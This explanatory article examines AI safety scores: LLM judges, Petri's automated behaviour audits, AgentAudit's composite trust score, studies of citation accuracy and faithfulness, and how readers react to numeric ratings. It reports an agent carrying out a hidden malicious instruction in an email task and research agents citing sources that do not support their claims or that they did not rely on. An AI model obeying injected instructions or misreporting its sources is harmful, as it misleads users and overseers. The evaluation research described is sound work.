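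Gautam and colleagues compared two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. At the largest size, Borealis scored 43.7 and Gemma 37.6. Given the variation between runs, the six-point gap has a margin of error of a little over four points, so Borealis's lead on these scenarios is probably real. Borealis also had a lower rate of critical failures, at 15.3% against Gemma's 22.8%. On the scenarios about language, Borealis's average score was 1.6 points higher than Gemma's, but its rate of critical failures was also 3.8 percentage points higher. An agency that cares most about the worst cases in that category might reasonably choose Gemma.

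In another comparison, a Qwen model judged both Qwen and Gemma models. On scenarios about system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, Qwen models scored between 77 and 91 and Gemma models between 3 and 20. Gautam and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in the models' behaviour. Favouritism seems unlikely to explain a gap of about 75 points alone, but repeating the comparison with a judge from another model family could show how much it contributed.

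The SimpleAudit release is unusually complete. For each run, the tool saves the names and settings of the three models, the scenario version, the rubric, the full conversation, the verdict and the score. Gautam and colleagues also publish the scripts behind every table and figure. An outsider can therefore keep the conversations and replace only the judge, or rerun the scenarios with a tougher auditor.

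### Behaviour scores in system cards

AI developers publish similar scores in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards, for example, include automated audits in which one model tests the new model in many simulated situations and another scores the transcripts for traits such as deception or flattery. Anthropic has also released Petri, an open-source tool for this kind of audit. By default, Petri's judge model scores each transcript on 38 dimensions.

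Petri's developers caution that its scores are more informative in relative than in absolute terms. A different judge or set of scenarios could change the number in a claim such as "the model scores 1.5 for deception", so a chart that compares a new model with its predecessor, using the same scenarios and judge, fits this advice better than a score reported alone.

Gautam and colleagues put Petri through the same checks as their own tool. A dimension called "concerning" passed them all and separated ordinary from altered models almost perfectly. Others failed in instructive ways:

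- **Bizarre behaviour.** The score depended mostly on the target, but it did not reliably separate ordinary models from altered ones. For one size of model, AUROC was 0.39, which is worse than guessing. It seemed to track the models' ability more than their safety.
- **Admirable behaviour.** The choice of judge explained at least as much of the variation as the choice of target.

Of the 38 dimensions, 24 didn't help to compare the models. Thirteen never registered anything, eight registered something in fewer than 5% of transcripts, and three registered often enough but barely distinguished the models. These dimensions can still be useful to Anthropic, which designed Petri to find surprising behaviour for people to examine. Gautam and colleagues ran it on small models and Norwegian scenarios, where some forms of misconduct may not arise. But a publisher who averaged all 38 dimensions into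 a safety score would be including a lot of noise and several things other than safety.

A reader of a system card should also find out whether the judge came from the same developer as the model under test.

### AgentAudit's composite trust score

Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, combine judged scores into one number for how far to trust an AI agent. They developed the framework in an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. It records every step an agent takes in a simulated task, such as booking a flight, and scores the record from 0 to 100 on ten components. Some components use exact comparisons with the right answer, and others use an LLM judge with a rubric.

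The composite is a weighted sum. Preserving the user's instructions and getting correct results from tools count for 15% each, while security counts for 8%. An agent with excellent marks elsewhere could therefore score zero on security and lose only about eight points. To prevent this, Nag and colleagues cap the composite at 30 if the agent scores 29.9 or less on security, faithfulness to the tools' results or consistency of execution.

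The cap limits how much high scores can offset a low one, but it also means that a tiny change in one score can sharply lower the composite. An agent with 95 on nine components and 30 for security gets a composite of 89.8. If the judge lowers the security score by a tenth of a point, the composite drops to 30. LLM judges are not nearly precise enough for such a small difference to justify that drop.

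Nag and colleagues ran five models on nine tasks. The averages were 95.1 for Claude Sonnet 5, 80.6 for GPT-5, 57.6 for Sarvam 105B, 45.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 22.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all of the gap between the top two comes from two tasks on which GPT-5 hit the cap. On the other seven, GPT-5 averaged 95.0 and Claude Sonnet 5 95.6. Each model ran each task only once, so a repeat could make the gap much smaller or larger.

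Claude Sonnet 5 judged every run and also ranked first, which Nag and colleagues disclose as a limitation. Their results can't rule out that it favoured itself, though ranking first doesn't prove that it did. The obvious next step would be to have another model mark the same 45 runs, which wouldn't need repeating because the framework scores saved records.

AgentAudit gives each run a score and a behavioural label, and the two sometimes conflict. On an email task with a hidden malicious instruction, it labelled Claude Sonnet 5 "Unsafe_Compliance", meaning that the agent understood the instruction and carried it out anyway. It labelled GPT-5 "Safe_by_incompetence", meaning that the agent avoided the attack only because it failed to understand the task. Yet Claude scored 91 on this task and GPT-5 scored 30. Both models also received the "Unsafe_Compliance" label on an ordinary trip-planning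 task, which Nag and colleagues included as a control without an attack. Either the labels or the scores must be wrong in some of these cases, but a reader who saw only the average scores would not notice.

The name "trust" also overstates what the composite measures. Gemini 2.5 Flash seldom complied with attacks but came last, almost entirely because it used tools badly. Sarvam 105B scored 35 points higher even though AgentAudit classed it as unsafe and compliant on four of the nine tasks. That order might be acceptable to a user worried about mistakes, but probably not to one worried about attackers.

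### Why use a machine judge at all

Raters use language models as judges because there are so many answers to score. The study with 20 models kept 4,520 answers, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need about 150 hours. Without a machine judge, most raters would test fewer models on fewer prompts, or repeat their tests less often.

A machine judge can also be more consistent than a group of people, because it applies the same rubric to every answer and doesn't get tired. Human experts disagree with one another, and outsiders can't see by how much when a panel's individual grades are confidential, as the Future of Life Institute's are. A machine judge can give a reason for every mark at little cost, and anyone with the saved answers can run a different judge on them. In this respect, a well-logged machine score is easier to audit than an expert's grade.

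These advantages depend on validation, because a judge can make the same mistake consistently. Random errors average out over many answers, but a bias towards apologetic answers is as large after 4,520 answers as after ten. Checking for bias takes a feasible amount of human work. To estimate a specificity of about 0.95 to within two percentage points, a rater needs roughly 460 answers that people have judged safe, which take about 15 hours to read at two minutes each. Repeating this for 20 models would take about 300 hours, twice as long as reading all 4,520 answers, so most raters will have to accept wider margins or focus on the models whose order matters most.

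### Longterm Wiki's importance ratings

None of this is possible for a score that a language model produced on request and nobody documented. Longterm Wiki, an online reference about AI risk and related topics, shows figures such as "Importance: 52/100" beside AI safety sources. A reader could easily mistake such a figure for a rating of the source's quality, or even of the safety of what the source describes.

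The wiki's creator announced it as an experiment written entirely by language models, mainly with Anthropic's Claude Code. According to the announcement, every page has an importance rating, and the wiki tries to represent roughly the typical view of longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future. The 52 therefore most likely reflects how much the page's topic matters to longtermists, and it doesn't measure accuracy or safety.

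A model very probably chose the number, though it looks calculated because it isn't round. The creator said that Claude estimates many of the wiki's percentages and grades, and warned that any figure without a citation could well be a guess. The announcement doesn't include a rubric for importance, the prompt Claude received, or an explanation of how a page scored 52 differs from one scored 60.

The creator disclosed all this, and rough ratings are a sensible way to decide which pages of an experimental wiki to improve first. But the warning is in the announcement, not on the page where readers see the number and other writers can copy it. Labelling the number "Claude's estimate" and linking to the prompt would fix most of this problem. The wiki could also ask Claude for each score ten times and print the range. If the answers ran from 40 to 65, "medium importance" would be a more accurate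 label than 52.

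## Whether the sources a language model cites support its claims

Adding a link to a number doesn't necessarily give it a source. Suppose a chatbot writes that a company scored 72/100 for safety and links to a web page. The link can fail in four ways:

- The page doesn't exist.
- The page exists but doesn't contain the score, or gives it to something else.
- The page contains the score, but only as a copy or summary of someone else's rating.
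- The page contains the score, but the chatbot had already produced the number and then attached a page that seemed to match.

Readers can check whether a cited page exists by clicking the link, and whether it contains the score by reading it. If the page copied the score from elsewhere, finding the original takes longer. If the chatbot chose the score before it chose a page to cite, readers cannot tell from the answer.

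A source can also support a claim and still be too weak for the reader's purpose, as *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

In the newest studies, the typical error is citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026) asked six AI systems, including OpenAI's Astra, whether certain research questions were still open. When all six received the same real papers, independent checks rejected 26 (68%) of their 38 claims that a paper closely matched the question. The sample is small, so the true share could be as low as 38%.

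Language models make similar errors with numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found 53 numerical claims that the agents' own files didn't support. In 47 of them, the value was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. The equivalent error for a safety score would be to report a 79 that is another model's score, or a privacy sub-score instead of the total. A reader who searched the cited page for "79" would find it and might not check what it referred to.

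Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, audited web citations from 14 models. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with links. Software then matched each claim to its link and fetched the page, and an LLM judge decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. These are six of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
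|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of these models now have successors, but newer versions didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

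The last column probably understates how often the pages support the claims. If a passage has one link at the end, the software applies it to every earlier sentence without a link, including sentences it may not have been intended to support. The judge also counts uncertain cases as failures. Although the study describes 130 questions, every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30.

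When the models searched more, the pages they cited supported a smaller share of their claims. With at most two tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150 calls, the figures were 17% and 58%, though nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload. Another possibility is that models make more specific claims after reading more, and those are harder to support.

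*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced where such errors arise in three open-source research systems. In these systems, some agents search and summarize, others write notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. The paper compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received, counting both unsupported statements and missing citations as errors. In one system, agents that summarized a single page made errors in 0.9% of sentences. In another, agents that summarized all the results of a search together made errors in 62% of sentences. The second system's orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in its final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were faulty citations.

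### Earlier audits of medicine and news

SourceCheckup, a project described in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, splits answers to medical questions into individual statements and checks each against the sources cited for it. An early round put 1,200 questions to five models, and a later version, published in 2025, covered seven. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that the later version found between 50% and 90% of the models' responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

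Error rates are much higher for whole responses than for single statements because a response counts as fully supported only if every statement in it is supported. If each statement independently has a 90% chance of being supported, a response with ten statements has a 35% chance of being fully supported. A quoted error rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is for statements or responses.

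Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers overall. The rate was 72% for Gemini and averaged 18% for the other three assistants. Gemini often credited a broadcaster without linking to it, which the prompts may have encouraged by asking the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

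The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that look like research but don't support the text. Perplexity, for instance, listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. The answer referred to only three of them, and one of the others was a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak.

### Pages and papers that don't exist

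*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten older models and research agents. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't open. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented 3.0% of its links and Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent 13.3%. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

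Some tools did far worse on a narrower task. In February 2025, for the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. It chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Grok 3 gave 200 citations, 154 of which led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. People rarely ask a chatbot to identify an excerpt, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

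Invented references also get into published research, where other people and models may cite them again. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 of them from 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Sixty-six were entirely invented, and 27 had some false details. Four used a different work's identifier, so a reader who looked up only the identifier would have found a real paper.

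Nobody knows precisely how common fabricated references are. A study in *The Lancet*, summarized in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found 4,046 in about 2.5 million biomedical papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) also covered 2.5 million papers but estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 alone. The two studies used different collections of papers, and the *Lancet* study checked only references with a standard identifier, which a fabricated reference may lack.

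Software that detects fabricated references can also flag real ones by mistake. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in surveys of AI research were fabricated. After a second audit, which used the source files of 50 surveys, the paper revised the rate to about 0.14%. The original figure came from errors in extracting and classifying the references.

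### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a citation as faithful if the answer causally depends on the cited document. In its example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" and then cite a document that agrees. This citation is correct but unfaithful because the model didn't rely on the document for its answer. The paper calls this practice post-rationalization.

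Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for it as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four words from one of its sentences into a passage that it didn't cite for that sentence.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

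They also measured how often the model cites that passage without the added words, and subtracted:

effect = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | words not added)

In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article was still available.

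The citation moved for 13% of claims (145 of 1,123) on questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on another set of questions. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old, so current leading models may behave differently. Three research agents built on Qwen2.5-7B and trained with rewards for correct answers were no more faithful.

The subtraction matters because the model may cite a passage with or without the added words. When the researchers added the words to passages that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited those passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. It cited them every time without the added words, so the words did not cause the high rates.

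This test can err in both directions. A model that answers from memory and then picks the right passage will pass, although its citation is unfaithful. A model that fails may have read the added words and treated them as evidence. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside a model instead and found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

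Readers mostly need a correct citation for a grade that someone else has published, because they can look the grade up themselves. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model actually relied on the sources it cites, matters more when the model produced the score. No page contains such a score, so the citations serve only as reasons for it. A rater could test whether a cited document influenced the score by removing it and asking for the score again several times, since scores vary between runs. If the score stayed the same, the document probably had little influence, unless another one contained the same information.

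### Following a grade back to the report

Even a working link often leads to something other than the original source. In a Tow Center test using ten *Texas Tribune* articles, Perplexity Pro cited versions republished on other sites for three of them, despite Perplexity's partnership with the *Tribune*. In the EBU study, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Wikipedia. The Wikipedia page attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article.

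A safety grade can lose something at every step of such a chain. The later steps in this example are invented, but the grade is real:

| Step | What the reader sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | OpenAI averages 2.31 out of 4, a C+ | |
| News article | "OpenAI gets a C+ for safety" | the exact average |
| Aggregator, a site that collects ratings | "OpenAI: 58/100" | the edition and the original scale |
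| Chatbot | "ChatGPT scores 58/100 for safety" | the object rated, which was a company |

The aggregator treats a C+ as 2.3 points out of 4, which is 57.5%. Another aggregator might use the 77% to 79% that a C+ usually represents in American schools and list OpenAI at 78. That score would look comparable to the 77 to 83 that Superagent gave OpenAI's models, even though Superagent's scores measure something else.

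The claim also lacks a date. OpenAI's grade fell to a C in the July 2026 edition, so someone who checked the claim against that edition might conclude that the aggregator had misquoted the grade. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for that edition on June 3, 2026, so even the latest grade doesn't reflect later events.

Leaving out the name of a domain can be just as misleading. In the 2026 edition, the highest overall grade is a C+, but no company got above a C- for existential safety, the domain about preventing catastrophe. An article that reported "no company above C-" without naming the domain would seem to contradict the overall grades.

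The institute's report isn't always the original source either. Its evidence includes companies' survey answers, so the information behind part of a company's grade may come from the company itself.

### What software can check

Software can easily find dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker to use while writing. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visitors or charged for access.

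It is also easy to check whether a quotation appears in its source. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash backed all 612 of its clinical claims with quotations that passed such a check. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98% of its claims, and the older GPT-4.1 mini for 63% at best. An exact quotation can still be irrelevant or out of context.

Deciding whether a passage supports a claim is harder. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, automatic labels matched human labels for 38 of 50 sentences. When the systems in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* rechecked their own work, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong claims and kept nine of the 12 correct ones.

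Such figures can make an automatic approval look safer than it is. For *GANDR* (2026), two annotators with legal training reviewed 148 statements that a checker had already labelled, of which it had flagged 111 and approved 37. They agreed with 80% of its warnings, or about 89, and it had caught 88% of the statements they questioned. The checker therefore missed about 13 problems, all among the 37 statements it had approved, so the annotators questioned about a third of what it approved.

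Checkers also reject good citations. *Peerify* (2026) analysed 150 such errors. In some, the checker had found the right passage but rejected the citation over a minor detail, such as an exact count. In others, it had not found the passage. A checker could reject a correct citation of a safety grade for the second reason, because software that extracts only the text of the Future of Life Institute's web page can miss the letter grades in its scorecard.

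A person still has to judge whether the source rates the right thing, whether the edition is current and whether the publisher is in a position to know. Claims that something did not happen or does not exist also need careful reading. Perplexity reported that, according to a Georgian broadcaster, Elon Musk had not made a Nazi salute, when the broadcaster's website had nothing on the question. A chatbot could similarly report that a company had not run safety tests when it had run them but not published them.

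## What a single number does to its readers

Few people who see a safety grade will trace it to the original report, so its influence depends on how they interpret the number alone. Psychologists have studied how people use numbers to choose between hotels or between job candidates, and economists have studied how they respond to ratings of hospitals, colleges and investment funds. None of these studies used an AI safety score, but similar effects appear in very different settings, so it is plausible to infer that readers treat AI safety scores the same way.

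### Numbers outweigh words

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In a typical experiment, people chose between two options, each better on one of two attributes. A random half saw the first attribute as a number and the second in words or pictures, and the other half saw the reverse. For example, 1,000 people chose between a $100 hotel with three stars and a $400 hotel with five. When the ratings were numbers and the prices were rows of symbols, 51.6% chose the $400 hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers and the ratings were rows of stars.

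The researchers call this "quantification fixation". These four experiments had about 1,000 participants each:

| Option | Chosen when its advantage was the number | Chosen when its weakness was the number | Effect size h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive hotel with a better rating | 51.6% | 33.0% | 0.38 |
| Intern with a better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 0.36 |
| Conference site with better connections | 78.0% | 60.8% | 0.38 |
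| Worker with a better mathematics score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 0.25 |

The effect size compares two shares, p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

The internship experiment is the closest parallel to AI grades. Each candidate had one letter grade and one percentage range, such as 93–97%. Both formats are familiar, but the percentages carried more weight. A buyer who sees Superagent's 81/100 for a Claude model and the Future of Life Institute's C+ for its developer might likewise rely more on the 81, just because of its format.

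Another experiment, with 2,000 people, shows that the distortion comes from mixing numbers and words. Participants chose which of two engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance but less likely to stay with the company. When both likelihoods were given as numbers, 27.9% chose the engineer more likely to advance, and when both were in words, 32.7% did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The share rose to 44.2% when only the likelihood of advancing was a number, and fell to 21.8% when only the likelihood of staying was. A publisher could avoid this distortion by presenting every domain in the same format.

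The effect can also cost people money. In the last experiment in the table, each participant hired a real online worker, whose score in a trivia game determined the participant's bonus. Workers' mathematics scores predicted their trivia scores better than their scores in a game about angles did. Participants who saw the angles score as a number gave it too much weight and earned 6% less than those who saw the mathematics score as a number.

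Chang and colleagues think people give more weight to numbers because they are easy to compare. The effect was weaker when the numbers were awkward, such as 23/92 instead of 25/100. It was also weaker among people who felt less comfortable with numbers, but skill with numbers made no difference, so technical readers are not obviously less susceptible than anyone else. The researchers found no sign that people treat information as more important because it is given as a number. Participants were about equally likely to call a restaurant's cost more important than its distance whether the cost or the distance was the one given as a number.

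These were quick choices between two options, and a company that spends months choosing an AI supplier may be less easily swayed. When one side of a choice is hard to measure, the researchers advise presenters to stress how large the unmeasured difference is, according to Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers*. For an AI supplier, that could mean explaining what a weak whistleblower policy has led to, next to the percentage of attacks its model resists.

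### Precise figures and anchors

A precise figure can seem better founded than a round one. Kolenda's *Quantification Fixation*, a marketing guide, cites Zhang and Schwarz's 2012 finding that a project sounds more likely to run late when its length is given as "1 year" than as "52 weeks". By the same logic, an average of 2.66 might seem more credible than "between a C+ and a B". But precision doesn't explain quantification fixation. When Chang and colleagues described a restaurant's price as either $35 or $25 to $45, the numerical attribute had an advantage both times.

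A number can also act as an anchor, pulling later estimates towards it even when it is irrelevant. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. If safety scores work the same way, a reader who has seen "81/100" may still judge the model fairly safe after learning that the score measures something other than safety.

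### What happens when the number comes with a range

Publishers may leave out margins of error because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a range, and some saw it with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower.

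The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Across the four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in its source by a negligible 0.03. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21.

The team then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a live article answered questions about it. Some had read that unemployment had risen to an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They considered the figure slightly less certain than readers who saw no range (d = 0.19), but the range had no significant effect on their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

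Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using a figure for how many older people with COVID-19 needed hospital care. On a seven-point scale, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and had no significant effect on trust in the source. In a follow-up with 2,309 people in the UK, a range had no significant effect on either. But Kerr and colleagues cite another COVID-19 study in which a range around a forecast of deaths reduced trust in scientists.

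These results suggest that a safety rater could print a margin of error without losing much credibility. However, in the British follow-up, people who read that there were about 555 deaths a day, with a range from 439 to 698, considered the figure no less certain than people who saw no range did. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range didn't change how uncertain people thought the number was. Ranges may therefore reduce trust so little partly because readers don't know how to interpret them. A rater could explain what the margin means for the ranking, for instance that a model's score is too close to the next three to separate them. The experiments didn't test a sentence like that, which is more specific than the vague one that reduced trust.

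Describing a fall in unemployment as "an estimated 116,000" rather than "116,000" had no detectable effect on how certain readers thought the number was. Raters who fill gaps in their data with estimates therefore can't rely on the word "estimated" alone to warn readers that those values are uncertain. A label such as "Claude's estimate" on a language model's score probably wouldn't warn them either, unless it came with a range.

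### Hospitals, colleges and funds

Field data, unlike experiments, can show whether a published rating changes what people do with their health, education or savings. But a hospital that rises in a ranking may attract more patients because it has improved. Economists therefore look for cases where the rating changes but the quality doesn't, or where people could have reacted to only one of them.

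Pope (2008), in *Reacting to Rankings*, studied the hospital rankings in the magazine U.S. News & World Report, which list the top 40 to 50 hospitals in each specialty. The data covered patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Pope compared each hospital department with itself in other years:

log(patients) = β × previous year's rank + department effect + year effect + error

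The department effect removes lasting differences in quality and size, and the year effect removes national trends. Pope reversed the ranks so that a higher value is better. β was about 0.009, so moving up one place brought roughly 0.9% more non-emergency patients. The average department moved by 5.5 places a year, so the rankings shifted about 5% of its patients annually.

Three checks support the claim that the rank caused this:

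- Emergency patients, who have little time to compare hospitals, didn't respond to the rank.
- Next year's rank had no significant effect on this year's patients. The data behind each ranking were one to three years old, so people who had noticed the changes in quality themselves should have reacted before it came out.
- The effect stayed about the same size when Pope held constant the detailed quality score that the magazine printed beside each rank.

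An example from Pope shows how the last check works. In 1998, the University of California hospital in San Francisco fell from sixth to eighth place for digestive disorders when its score dropped, putting it behind its sister hospital in Los Angeles. A few years later, the gap between their scores changed by the same amount, but their ranks stayed the same. Patients who followed the scores would have reacted equally to both changes, while those who followed the ranks would have reacted only to the first. Pope couldn't tell whether patients or the doctors who referred them were reading the rankings.

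According to the magazine, reputation among doctors, mortality and other hospital characteristics each counted for a third of the score. But reputation varied far more than mortality, so it explained about 95% of the variation in the scores, while mortality explained less than 1%. Patients who switched hospitals because of a rank were therefore mostly following the opinions of surveyed doctors. Paruolo and colleagues also found cases where an indicator's influence differed from its weight.

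Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, studied college rankings using changes in the U.S. News formula, which can move a college up or down without any change at the college. Moving up one place raised applications by about one percentage point. When the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, the rankings had no effect, even though readers had the quality data and the method for calculating the ranks.

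Position on the page matters too. *Perceptions of Institutional Quality* (Meyer, Hanson and Hickman, 2017) found that applications fell by 2% to 6% when a college dropped out of the top 50, with no matching drop in its quality score. The first page of the printed rankings ended at about 50, and *Getting on the Front Page* (Bowman and Bastedo, 2009) had found that reaching that page gave colleges a substantial boost. The drop in applications was larger in the earlier years of the 2017 study's data, when the printed guide mattered more, so the page break probably explains part of it. Round numbers may explain the rest. According to Poets&Quants' *The Psychology of Business School Rankings* (2023), interest in a business school rises much more when it enters the top 10, 25 or 50 than when it gains a place elsewhere.

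The clearest evidence comes from investment. In March 2016, the research firm Morningstar began rating the sustainability of more than 20,000 mutual funds on a scale of one to five globes. Hartzmark and Sussman (*Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, 2018) estimate that over the next 11 months the rating moved $24 to $32 billion into five-globe funds and $12 to $15 billion out of one-globe funds. Before the launch, money had flowed into the two groups at similar rates. Morningstar had built the ratings from information that was already public, so investors were reacting to how it was presented.

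Morningstar gave five globes to the top 10% of each category. Among 265 emerging-market funds in June 2016, the 26th had five globes and the 27th had four. Funds just above and just below this cutoff are nearly identical, yet those just above it attracted more money each month, by about 0.6% of their assets. At the cutoff between one and two globes, the difference was about 0.4%. Whether a fund had two, three or four globes made no significant difference. Each fund's page also showed its exact score and percentile in smaller type, but investors largely ignored these, except for funds at the very extremes.

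The boundary between two letter grades might affect readers of AI ratings in the same way. Readers who react as the fund investors did would notice OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C in the Future of Life Institute's index and miss Google DeepMind's larger drop in score, which left its grade at C.

Investors also inferred things from the globes that Morningstar had not rated. In an experiment, Hartzmark and Sussman found that business students and online participants expected funds with more globes to earn higher returns at lower risk. The real five-globe funds did not earn higher returns over 11 months, although that is a short period. A high safety grade could similarly lead people to expect a more accurate or more private product, even if the rater never assessed accuracy or privacy.

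### How the press reported the AI Safety Index

Coverage of the Future of Life Institute's index includes examples of these risks. The articles show how journalists presented the grades, but not what readers concluded from them.

Axios explained the July 2026 edition fairly thoroughly for a short article. It described the seven reviewers, their 37 indicators and their evidence, and listed the companies that hadn't answered the institute's survey. It also said that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. eWeek called the index more useful as a benchmark of how companies govern themselves than as a ranking of products, and advised buyers to ask for current test results and plans for handling incidents.

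The Independent covered the previous edition in *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* (2025). The headline presented poor grades for company practices as a finding about the most harmful AI, and according to a picture caption, researchers had rated "apps like ChatGPT and Gemini". The article itself correctly described an assessment of companies, with Alibaba Cloud in last place, and did not compare how much harm different apps do.

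Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, a Tech Brew article that Fortune republished, explained in one sentence who the reviewers were and what they had read. But according to the article's headline, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible on "an existential safety index". Existential safety was only one domain of the index, and although the three companies failed it, each received a D or D- overall.

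### Four ways to misread a grade

A rank shows which companies are ahead of others, but not how good any of them are. Axios reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth. In the same edition, the reviewers named Meta among four companies that had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. Meta could have climbed because other companies did worse, so its higher rank doesn't show that its practices had improved.

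The Independent's headline encourages readers to mistake a company grade for a product grade. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Kulp that companies had made some improvements, such as Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. That is a good reason to raise a company's grade, but it doesn't change how Gemini answers a teenager in distress. Mistral, which got an F in 2026, raised a related objection with Axios. Its customers can modify its open-weight models and add their own safety controls, so two products built on the same model may differ a lot in safety. That is a good reason not to apply the F to every product that uses Mistral's models, though it doesn't excuse weak practices at the company.

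Readers may take a score's decimals as a sign of precision, but the judgements behind them are much less exact. eWeek gave Anthropic's average as 2.66 and OpenAI's as 2.28. The second decimal helps readers check how close a company is to a grade boundary. But if the seven reviewers count equally and one of them had graded OpenAI a third of a letter higher throughout, its average would have risen by about 0.04, enough to restore its C+. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is much more secure, because the same change would close only about a ninth of the gap.

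Readers may take a number as established fact even when its source is missing. The Independent quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that AI chief executives admit the risk of losing control could be "one in 10, one in five, even one in three". The article doesn't include the executives' names or the dates of their estimates. Russell argues that they can't justify their numbers, but a reader may remember only the one in three. A link wouldn't necessarily help, because cited pages often fail to support the claim.

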